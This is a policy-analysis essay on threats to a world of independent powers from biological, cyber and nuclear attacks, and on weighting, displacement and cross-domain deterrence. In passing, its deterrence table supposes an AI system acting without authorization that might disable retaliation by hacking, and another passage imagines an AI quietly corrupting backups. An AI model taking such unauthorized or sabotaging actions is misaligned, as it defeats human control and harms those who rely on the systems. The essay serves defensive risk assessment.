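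Giving every American a reusable respirator would be affordable. If each one cost $30 and lasted ten years, the total would be about $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is roughly 0.1% of US military spending. Cleaning the air in every home, school and office would cost far more.

Even the respirators would cost 200 times the $50 million that the group in the earlier example needed to start an epidemic. Attack may therefore remain cheaper than defense indefinitely, but a rich country can afford the difference, and the equipment would also reduce natural disease.

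aghuff argues that defenders have a structural advantage, because their investments help against every later threat while an attacker has to start each plot from the beginning. This is a good argument for filters and vaccine factories. It is less good for knowledge, since published research and downloadable AI models also stay available to the next attacker.

These defenses also differ in how much warning they need. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (RAND, 2025) considers three especially difficult threats, including a "fast" and a "silent" scenario. In the fast scenario, a lethal disease spreads rapidly from person to person, and respirators would help if people already had them at home. In the silent one, a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, so nobody would know to put a respirator on. Air cleaning that runs all the time would still work,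 and genetic monitoring of wastewater might reveal the pathogen sooner.

In the "saturating" scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria might. Reducing person-to-person spread would not be enough, because people could still catch it from their surroundings. They might need protected buildings for years.

Most buildings have only ordinary ventilation, and most households have no respirators. An attacker using a pathogen that spreads through the air therefore has a large advantage today. Defenders could greatly reduce that advantage with technology that mostly exists already, but they would need to have it in place before an attack.

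### Why few states have wanted biological weapons

An offensive advantage need not lead states to arm. Cross and Carus find in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900. The number of programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s. In April 2025, the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs, that Iran still intended to research such weapons, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns.

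Most of the programs employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use on record. Cross and Carus think this is mainly because the weapons are not very useful to states. A contagious disease is hard to aim and may spread back across the border. States also keep their programs secret, so the weapons bring no prestige and are poor deterrents. France, Britain and the United States gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons.

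They conclude that an arms race is highly unlikely. Biology has advanced enormously in recent decades, but the number of state bioweapons programs has not risen, which is good evidence that better technology doesn't by itself make states want these weapons.

Cross and Carus acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Legitimate research and weapons research look almost the same, and intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small secret program. The agencies badly underestimated even the Soviet program, which employed tens of thousands of people. The number of known programs is therefore a minimum, and the actual number could rise for some time before outsiders noticed.

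States might also find new uses for biological weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that genetically engineered weapons favor offense because they are hard to detect and trace. A Hoover Institution (2025) report on biosecurity suggests that governments could use biology against insurgents. Cross and Carus expect assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock to be more likely than a deliberate pandemic. Such attacks could do serious harm but would not end a plural order.

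A state program can be dangerous even if the government never intends to start a pandemic. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The outbreak ended there because anthrax rarely spreads between people, but a contagious pathogen released by accident might keep spreading.

### Small groups and individuals

Small groups have fewer reasons to hold back from biological attacks, but also far less ability to carry them out. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s and killed nobody. Cross and Carus think only apocalyptic groups would want to cause a pandemic, and they report that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today.

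That is reassuring about organized groups but less so about individuals, who are harder to find. The danger depends on how many people are both able and willing to kill on a huge scale. Suppose again that one person in ten million is willing, and that skill in biology has nothing to do with willingness. If 10,000 people have the skill, the chance that any of them is willing is only one in 1,000. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, we should expect about one of them to be willing.

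The two kinds of attacker also call for different defenses. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommends nine measures, including controls on AI tools, screening of customers who buy biological materials, and monitoring for misuse. Denying materials and information might stop a lone individual, but a state or a well-funded group could probably get around such controls, so against them RAND puts more weight on making an attack harder and raising the chance of getting caught. Respirators and clean air would work against either kind of attacker, since they don't depend on knowing who released the pathogen or why.

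## Weighting domains by worst case and by recovery

The threat a domain poses to a world of independent powers depends on more than its offense-defense balance. By that balance alone, cybercrime would be among the gravest threats, since criminals break into company networks every day and the police catch few of them. But a retailer that loses a week's sales to hackers usually reopens, and such attacks don't bring down governments.

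The wave of ransomware that began in 2020 is a fair test because it was severe by the standards of cybercrime. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), the wave caused the highest losses cyber insurers had seen. The insurers raised prices, turned some customers away and demanded better security from the rest, and their market recovered. Ransomware gangs also have a reason to limit the damage, because they need their victims to be able to pay.

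Offense can therefore have the advantage in a domain for many years without threatening the plural order. The argument that the weakest domain decides whether the order survives depends on the assumption that a successful attack there could end it. Ordinary cybercrime cannot do this, but a rarer and much worse cyberattack might, so we need a way to judge how much each domain matters.

### Severity, recovery and likelihood

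The severity ceiling is the greatest harm a successful attack in a domain could do. Recoverability is the chance that the plural order can be restored afterward. Likelihood is the chance per year that an attack succeeds. Bank fraud is very likely and has a low ceiling, while a large nuclear attack is unlikely and has a very high one.

A disaster that kills more people can be easier to recover from. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years of 1347, yet Europe still had many independent powers afterwards. England and France, which were at war when the plague arrived, went back to fighting each other. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 killed a far smaller share of the population but ended French independence. France regained it four years later because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were still fighting. If Germany had defeated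 them too, there might have been nobody left to restore it.

An estimate of recoverability needs a time limit. Every empire so far has ended, so without a limit almost any conquest would count as recoverable. A generation is a reasonable limit for people who would have to live under the conqueror.

### A formula for the weight

A domain's weight is the chance per year that an attack in it ends the order for good:

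Weight = yearly chance of a successful attack × share of successful attacks from which the order cannot recover

The second factor is one minus recoverability. The table works through an example with invented figures.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a successful attack | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share from which the order cannot recover | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Weight | 0.01% | 0.05% |
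| Successful attacks expected in 1,000 years | 20 | 1 |

Successful cyberattacks are 20 times as common as successful biological attacks, but the biological domain has five times the weight. Each weight is a hazard, so we can add them to find the total danger from separate attacks.

The severity ceiling limits the second factor, though it doesn't appear in the formula. If the independent powers would survive even the worst attack in a domain, no attack there is unrecoverable and the domain's weight is zero, however often attackers succeed.

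The weight also doesn't depend on how large an attack has to be before we count it. If we included smaller cyberattacks, the yearly chance might rise from 2 percent to 20 percent. But the extra attacks would all be recoverable, so the unrecoverable share would fall to 1 in 2,000 and the weight would stay at 0.01 percent. Both factors have to use the same definition of an attack, because multiplying the frequency of ordinary ransomware by the recoverability of a ruined power grid would give a meaningless number.

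### How bad cyberattacks have been

The best-known destructive cyberattack is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence launched in 2017. It looked like ransomware but was built to wipe data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the harm in Ukraine itself at $560 million, a small part of that total.

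Johansmeyer, a security researcher who has also worked in insurance, thinks NotPetya's fame has distorted people's idea of the danger. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each did at least $800 million of damage, in 2025 dollars, to a large number of victims. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, which used an earlier list of 21 events, found that NotPetya's inflation-adjusted cost was about 30 percent below the list's average. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer 2025) puts the total for all such events at $326.4 billion, with no single event above $40 billion before adjusting for inflation. By comparison, Henderson and colleagues count five natural disasters in the last 20 years that each cost more than $100 billion.

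The figures are rough. Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles listing the worst computer viruses, and chose among them partly by judgment. He had only one estimate for ten of the 24 events. But even if the true total were ten times higher, it would equal only about 3 percent of one year's world output, spread over a quarter of a century.

The usual explanation is that people can reverse much of the damage. A company can often restore its data from a backup, whereas Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of separate places in need of physical repair, according to War on the Rocks. People also react while an attack is spreading. During NotPetya, companies it had not yet reached began switching off their computers.

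### Insurers' scenarios

Future losses could exceed past ones, so insurers also model attacks that have not happened. The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published scenarios for a cyberattack on a major payments system, a human pandemic and a geopolitical conflict. For each scenario, they estimate how far world output would fall below its expected path over five years. The averages in the table give more weight to the more likely versions of each scenario.

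| Scenario | Mildest version | Average | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $41.7 trillion |
| Conflict | $7.8 trillion | $14.5 trillion | $50 trillion |

Lloyd's also multiplies each loss by its chance of happening within five years, which gives an expected loss of $140 billion for the cyberattack and $396 billion for the pandemic. These figures imply that the pandemic is somewhat less likely than the cyberattack, at about 2.9 percent against 3.9 percent, but its expected loss is almost three times as large. The weighting formula uses the same reasoning, with permanent loss in place of money.

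None of these scenarios comes close to ending the plural order. The worst pandemic in the table would reduce world output by 6.4 percent over five years, while Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization was a fall of more than half for over a decade. The conflict scenario concerns closed shipping routes, sanctions and damaged infrastructure, and a war could be far worse than that. Insurers have little reason to model a disaster that neither they nor their customers would survive.

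Johansmeyer thinks the cyber scenarios are already too extreme. In 2015, Lloyd's and the Cambridge center estimated that a cyberattack that cut off power to 93 million Americans could cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost less than $10 billion. Johansmeyer doubts that doubling the number of people could raise the cost more than 24 times. The comparison would be stronger if it accounted for how long the power was out. In 2003, most people had power again within a day or two. A blackout that lasted for weeks would spoil food, stop water pumps and close factories, so its cost could grow much faster than the number of people affected.

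### The ceilings for biology and nuclear war

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Neither ended the independence of a major power. The Black Death shows that even a much deadlier disease can leave many independent powers in place. But medieval villages grew most of their own food, while a modern city would starve if its truck drivers and power workers died or stayed at home.

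Natural pandemics also don't show how bad an engineered one could be. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use mostly one form of each, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

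The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe. Their warning is based on what biologists know about immunity and ecology. No one has tested a living mirror bacterium, and it might grow poorly in nature. But if the scientists are right, the worst case in biology may be close to human extinction.

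In the worst estimates for nuclear war, most deaths come from hunger. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, how much it would cool the planet, and how much food each country could then produce. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

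These estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air for years. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a severe winter. The number of deaths also depends on whether countries share food and can quickly switch crops. Even without a nuclear winter, a large nuclear war could destroy the governments and main cities of several great powers in a day.

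The worst cases in biology and nuclear war are therefore much more severe than any recorded cyberattack suggests for the cyber domain. How much weight to give them still depends on how often such attacks happen and whether the order could recover.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give a useful account of what makes recovery possible. They describe three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is:

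p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If e is instead the chance that a global catastrophe permanently ends the plural order, the formula gives a domain's weight. In that case, c is the yearly chance of a successful attack, and g × e is the share of those attacks that are unrecoverable.

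In the invented example, a successful biological attack happened in 0.1 percent of years and was unrecoverable half the time. That half could arise if five in eight such attacks spread worldwide and the order failed to recover from four in five of those. Better outbreak detection that halved the share spreading worldwide would then halve biology's weight, just as halving the number of attacks would.

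Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defenders should ask which of the three numbers they can halve the most times with the money they have. A number close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. For example, little can keep the damage local once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and storing food. A large nuclear attack is similarly hard to contain because it leaves only minutes to respond. An epidemic starts small, so an early response can achieve far more.

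They recommend finding damage early, staying ready to respond at all times, and making sure that the disaster can't disable the response. A power company, for instance, shouldn't keep its blackout plans only on a computer. For resilience, they discuss food supplies and shelters that could support people without outside help, and note that some people already live in isolated places or spend months on submarines. They also warn that specialization and dependence on distant suppliers can gradually weaken resilience, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

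For a plural order to recover, several governments would have to keep enough officials, records and industry to start working again, and enough military strength to stop a less damaged rival from taking them over. Spare transformers for a power grid and paper copies of a ministry's records therefore make recovery more likely in a way that the survival of an isolated fishing village does not.

### If attackers outpace repairs

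Future cyberattacks may do more harm than their reassuring record suggests. As more of the economy runs on software, an attack can stop more of it at once, and fewer people remember how to do the work by hand. Weapons also run on software, so a cyberattack might cause or worsen a war, which would make its worst case much worse than that of an attack that only destroyed data.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could make cyber damage effectively permanent by letting attackers disable systems faster than defenders can restore them. Suppose hackers disable 10 electrical substations a day and repair crews can restore 12, so the crews keep up. If AI lets the hackers disable 15 a day, the number out of service grows by three a day and reaches 90 after a month. The grid as a whole would keep getting worse even though the crews could repair any individual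 substation.

Hackers can also make recovery harder. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that an AI system could spend weeks quietly corrupting a company's backups, so that restoring them would bring back the damage. Some attacks break equipment too. In a 2007 US government test, a cyberattack destroyed a 27-ton generator. Replacing a very large transformer can take 18 months to three years.

The example assumes the hackers can keep up their pace, but operators might disconnect the substations, run them by hand or close the flaw the hackers were using. Bahrami and colleagues concede that AI also speeds up defense and that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run by AI. Both lead authors work for companies with an interest in AI security, Dreadnode and Cisco.

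The nearest real case they describe is Iran, which they say Israel attacked repeatedly. Hackers disabled about 80 percent of the country's gas stations in October 2021 and about 70 percent in December 2023. Two years of repairs and warnings hadn't kept the hackers out, but Iran had got the stations working again between the attacks, and its government survived both.

If attackers began to cause damage faster than defenders could repair it for weeks at a time, that would be a warning sign, because past recoveries would then be a poor guide to future ones. In the invented example, cyber's weight would match biology's if one successful cyberattack in 40 were unrecoverable, instead of one in 200. The argument doesn't show that cyberattacks can already end a plural order.

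### Estimating events that have never happened

The 24 major cyber events on Johansmeyer's list are too few to distinguish easily between those two figures. If one event in 40 were unrecoverable, there would be a 54 percent chance that all 24 were recoverable. If it were one in 200, the chance would be 89 percent. The list is even weaker evidence about future attacks that use much better AI.

Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate the worst cyber events from smaller ones. They used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with several victims each. They then fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer. Extending this pattern suggests that an event costing about $200 billion would happen once every 206 years on average. But when they refitted the power law to 10,000 random resamplings of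 the data, the resulting estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times that average.

Different methods also give widely different estimates. On Henderson and colleagues' figures, a cyber event costing about $2 trillion would happen roughly once every 900 years. Lloyd's gives a 3.32 percent chance of a $2.2 trillion attack in the next five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would make it several times more likely than the five-year figure implies. Including the more severe versions, the five-year figures imply an attack at least that costly about once every 125 years. The two methods measure losses somewhat differently, but that can hardly explain all of the difference. Lloyd's notes that cyber risk has few historical precedents or public databases. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), people in the industry disagree about whether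 the worst has already happened.

Using a single best guess would hide this uncertainty. Suppose the unrecoverable share of successful cyberattacks is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 20. The average is about one in 39, nearly all of it from the worse possibility. With a 2 percent yearly chance of a successful attack, cyber's weight would be about 0.05 percent, the same as biology's in the example. If we learned that the share was one in 1,000, cyber's weight would fall to 0.002 percent.

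Uncertainty about recovery matters more for cyber than for biology here. If we estimate that half of successful biological attacks and one in 200 successful cyberattacks are unrecoverable, a more pessimistic estimate could at most double biology's weight but could multiply cyber's by up to 200. The formula shows which of these guesses could change the ranking, and so are most worth investigating, but it can't make them reliable.

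### When people recover but plurality does not

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that extinction is not the only way humanity could permanently lose its potential. This distinction is especially important for a plural order, because people could survive a disaster and rebuild their cities under a single ruler who never gave up power.

How evenly a disaster strikes may matter more than how many people it kills. The Black Death weakened all of Europe's powers, so none could easily take over the rest. Smallpox, by contrast, reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, when the Aztecs were at war with the Spanish and their local allies. Many of the Spanish were immune because they had caught it as children, while the Aztecs had never been exposed to it. The city fell the following year, partly because smallpox had weakened the Aztecs far more than the Spanish.

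A modern attacker could create such a difference on purpose by vaccinating its own population before releasing a virus. It could also arise by accident, if a nuclear war ruined every great power but one. Or frightened survivors might accept a world authority strong enough to prevent a second attack. In each case, we could estimate how many people would survive and still know little about whether the plural order would survive.

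The best ways to prepare may also depend on whether the goal is to save the species or to preserve a plural order. One well-stocked shelter could save the species, but it would leave its owner in charge of whatever came next. A government that owned the only working vaccine factory could save most of the world's people and demand their obedience in return. Food stores, vaccine factories and spare transformers in many countries would do more to preserve a plural order, even if they saved no more lives in total.

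## How a change in one domain alters the others

Adding up the hazards of separate domains assumes that an improvement in one doesn't change the others. The weakest-link argument similarly assumes that defense elsewhere doesn't lower an attacker's chance of success in the weakest domain. Either assumption may be wrong if blocked attackers can move to another domain, or if one domain's defenses depend on another's.

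### What metal detectors did

Displacement is an attacker's move to another target or domain after defenders harden the first. Hijackings averaged more than 16 per quarter worldwide before US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973. Airports elsewhere soon did the same, and hijackings fell sharply, but a group that wanted hostages could still take them on the ground.

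Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, and tested whether the number of each kind shifted after airports installed metal detectors.

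Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that the shifts amounted to 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that attackers replaced 14 attacks with about 19. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic sites fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassins killed more diplomats and soldiers outside those sites.

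The fall in hijackings is better established than the rise in other attacks. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used a different method and also found that new attempts became less likely after checkpoints opened. But the detectors may not explain the whole fall. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) notes that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 got almost 30 years on average.

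CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarizes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change overall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not independent tests. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used another database and followed only groups that had attacked aviation before. They found that some alternative attacks became more common and others less common.

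### How much displacement cancels

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and a drop in crime at places or times the measure didn't cover in about as many. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original gain.

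An attacker blocked in one domain presumably chose that method because it offered the most for the money, so his second choice is worse for him, and some attackers will give up. In the earlier example with a yearly hazard of 0.7 percent in each of three domains, perfect military defense raised the order's chance of lasting a century from 12 to 25 percent. If half the hazard it removed reappeared in the other two domains, the chance would be 17 percent, so displacement would cancel much of the gain.

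The calculation treats every fatal attack as equally bad, but for lesser attacks, the harm each one does also matters. If a defense blocks ten attacks and six reappear in a form that does twice the harm, the defenders are worse off. Sandler thinks metal detectors and embassy walls pushed terrorists toward attacks that did society more harm. This is hard to confirm because a hijacking endangers many people but may kill nobody, while an assassination kills someone by definition.

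For a plural order, the main question is how much damage an attack can do in the domain that attackers move to. A group that plants bombs because it can't obtain a pathogen will do less damage than it wanted to, but a group that turns to pathogens because it can no longer plant bombs might do far more.

Attackers can also move to another country. International terrorists carried out one attack on US soil from 1998 to 2000, but 480 attacks on US interests worldwide. Sandler describes governments overspending on protection as each tries to divert attacks to other countries. Sharing intelligence can make this worse unless governments also coordinate their defenses, because a government that learns it is the preferred target will spend more to deflect the attack. Taking away a group's money avoids the problem, since the group can then do less of everything.

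### From terrorist groups to states

The terrorists in these studies switched between methods that require similar skills. People who can hijack a plane can probably take hostages in an office, but few of them could engineer a virus. Small groups will therefore probably switch domains less often than they switch targets, unless AI supplies the skills they lack.

States can act in several domains, but each domain suits different goals. Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, argues that cyberwar alone can't conquer territory and will mostly supplement physical force. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) supports only part of this. In 11 years of data, countries rarely used cyber operations to replace conventional ones, but they also rarely used them to assist conventional ones. They mostly used the two independently, because the two are hard to coordinate and serve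 different political purposes.

States may be more willing to change how much force they use. Five weeks before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues argued in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (2022) that fear of war with NATO had led Russia to rely on disguised troops, separatists and hackers since 2014. Ukraine had learned to counter these methods, so Russia had to choose between accepting a slow defeat, delaying it and invading. They warned that a state that gets better at resisting limited aggression can push its adversary into taking greater risks.

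Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, built a model in which such improvements can bring peace or provoke a war. Their data on Russian activity since the 1990s suggest that the threat from NATO partly restrained Russia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had other possible causes, so we can't conclude that Ukraine's success provoked it. But the invasion is a good reason not to assume that a state will give up when a method short of war fails.

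### When defenses share the same networks

A weakness in one domain can also spread to another. Arce and colleagues give an example from aviation, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. It was in a bag that another airline had screened in Malta, so Pan Am's passengers depended on a check that Pan Am didn't carry out. Armies, laboratories and power stations depend on computer networks in much the same way.

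The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. A weapon adds little to a country's military defense if an enemy can switch it off this way, though some of the officials responsible for the systems dismissed such test results as unrealistic.

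The spillover has been modest in real wars so far. Just before the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine, including some that its armed forces used. Bahrami and colleagues note that the opening cyberattacks on communications and energy were limited and that Ukraine recovered quickly. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) studied earlier fighting in Ukraine and the Syrian civil war, and found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on either.

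Bahrami and colleagues find clearer effects from cyberattacks where the attacker was already far stronger. Russian cyberattacks probably helped the invasion of Georgia in 2008, and Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela. Even in these cases, soldiers decided the outcome. Part of the explanation is that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to reduce the others.

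An invader may also prefer to leave a network running. Kostyuk and Dainotti studied internet outages in the war between Russia and Ukraine and found that disruption is more likely during mobile offensives. When the front is static, both sides have more reason to keep the internet working, because they use it for coordination, intelligence and deception.

Biological defense also depends on computer networks. In March 2020, a cyberattack forced the University Hospital in Brno, which housed one of Czechia's main COVID-19 testing laboratories, to shut down its computers. In 2017, the NotPetya malware disrupted production at the drug company Merck, which then had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from a US government stockpile. There is no publicly known case of hackers making a pathogen escape from a laboratory, but losing tests and vaccines for even a few weeks during a fast-moving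 outbreak could do great harm.

A cyberattack that states would survive can therefore endanger the plural order. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each decade of a major network failure that would not end the order by itself. The chance of an epidemic that does end it is 10 percent if the networks work and 50 percent if they fail. The total danger is then 14 percent per decade (0.9 × 10 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent). Better computer security that halved the chance of a network failure would cut the danger to 12 percent. If we looked at cyber alone, we would give this improvement no weight, because no cyberattack in the example ends the order by itself.

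### The walled country

Strengthening one defense can also weaken another. The Course Correct illustrates this with Countryland, the flat country that builds impenetrable walls to keep out its neighbors. One of them, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. Stateground has never used it because the disease might spread back across the border, and the country is too poor to protect its own people. Countryland's walls make the disease less likely to return, so they remove Stateground's main reason not to use the weapon.

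Suppose Stateground's government values the damage to Countryland at $10 billion and would lose $50 billion if the disease it released there spread back to Stateground. If the chance of that is 50 percent, the expected loss is $25 billion, and an attack isn't worthwhile. If Countryland's walls cut the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to $5 billion, and an attack looks worthwhile. The walls, which cost Countryland billions and were built to stop armies, have left it more exposed to disease.

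A wall that stops tanks would rarely keep out a contagious disease, because people still cross at checkpoints and airports, and the disease can return through a third country. The Course Correct accepts that the problem may disappear if many people still move between the two countries. It also suggests that Countryland could ally with Stateground, or spend on protection against disease even if that left it more vulnerable to its other neighbor.

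A new defense can be dangerous if it removes something that was holding an attacker back. States have had little use for contagious weapons, and one of the main reasons is fear that the disease will spread back to them. Anything that reduces this fear is therefore dangerous, such as a vaccine that only the attacker has. Missile defense can cause similar trouble by threatening a rival's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Someone who assessed only one domain would count either defense as a pure improvement.

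### Risks that arrive together

Separate assessments work well enough if different attackers threaten each domain and the defenses share no equipment, staff or networks. We should assess the domains jointly if either condition fails, or if one event, such as a war or the theft of a powerful AI model, could weaken several defenses at once.

The same change can have opposite effects in different domains. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, argue that countries behave more aggressively online as their internet access grows, while the economic and social changes that come with the internet make some older forms of conflict less rewarding.

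The effect of correlation depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose each of two domains has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given decade. In the third row of the table, one decade in ten brings a crisis in which each domain has a 55 percent chance of failing, compared with 5 percent in other decades, so the average for each domain is still 10 percent.

| How the failures are related | At least one domain fails | Both fail |
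|---|---|---|
| They never happen in the same decade | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% |
| A crisis makes both more likely | 17% | 3% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

If a failure in either domain would destroy the order, correlation between the failures reduces the danger, because some of them happen in the same decade. Treating the risks as independent, or adding them together, therefore overestimates the danger.

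If a conqueror has to win in both the military and cyber domains, the danger depends on how often the two defenses fail together. If each defense has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if the failures are independent, about 3 percent if occasional crises weaken both, and 10 percent if they always fail together. A strong army therefore makes up for weak computer security only if it can still fight when its computers are down.

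## Answering an attack in one domain with retaliation in another

An army can't stop a virus, but fear of military retaliation might deter a foreign government from releasing one. If the threat of retaliation works, offense can have a large advantage in biology for decades without any state exploiting that advantage. Retaliation is therefore the main way strength in one domain could make up for weakness in another.

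Political scientists call this cross-domain deterrence. In a 2019 book, Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke define it as making threats in one domain, or several kinds of threat at once, to stop an adversary from upsetting the status quo in another (cited in Sweijs and Zilincik, 2019, *Cross Domain Deterrence and Hybrid Conflict*). The practice is much older than the name. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) gives the example of Britain's navy, which long discouraged invasion by continental powers with larger armies.

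A country can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. If everyone has a good respirator, releasing a virus achieves less, so fewer people will try it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and they call the threat of retaliation deterrence by punishment. According to Schneider (2018), denial in cyber conflict works on many kinds of attacker, and a government doesn't have to be sure who they are or find the political will to strike back. But denial usually requires good defenses in the domain under attack, and a country that lacks them has to rely on punishment.

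### What a threat of retaliation needs

Punishment deters an attacker who expects to lose more from it than the attack would gain. The victim has to be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker has to have something to lose. It also has to believe that the victim would carry out the threat, and it must not be able to disable the victim's means of retaliation first. Roughly:

Expected loss = chance of identification × chance that the victim is willing to retaliate × chance that it still can × harm from retaliation

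Suppose a government would gain $10 billion from an attack and lose $50 billion if the victim retaliated. It estimates an 80 percent chance that it will be identified, a 50 percent chance that the victim is willing to retaliate, and a 90 percent chance that the victim's forces survive. Its expected loss is $18 billion, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If a better disguise cuts the chance of identification to 40 percent, the expected loss falls to $9 billion and the attack becomes worthwhile.

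These are the attacker's own estimates, so even excellent forensic laboratories won't deter an attacker who doesn't know the victim has them. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds that a threat has to come with reassurance, because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The table gives a rough judgment of how four kinds of attacker fare on each condition.

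| Attacker | Can the victim identify it? | Does it have something to lose? | Would it believe the threat? | Could it disable retaliation first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State using a cyberattack | Usually, after some months | Yes | More for major attacks than minor ones | Possibly, through command networks |
| State using a pathogen | Perhaps never | Yes | Less, if it expects the victim to be unsure | Unlikely |
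| Small group | Often, but not always | Little | Often, but it may not care | No |
| AI system acting without authorization | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possibly, by hacking |

### Retaliating for cyberattacks

Sweijs and Zilincik argue that governments have identified the culprits behind many cyberattacks, which counters the common claim that hackers can't be deterred because nobody can tell who they are. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 and Russia for the NotPetya malware of that June, but took seven or eight months to do so in each case. War on the Rocks notes that a government needs to know quickly and confidently enough to act, which is harder than finding out eventually.

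Cyber weapons also make poor threats. Bahrami and colleagues describe how a government that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an enemy also shows the enemy what to repair. In its 2023 cyber strategy, the US Department of Defense conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve deter little by themselves. Missiles and aircraft remain just as effective after a government shows them off, which is one reason to answer hacking with threats from another domain. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to respond to cyberattacks by all necessary means, including military ones.

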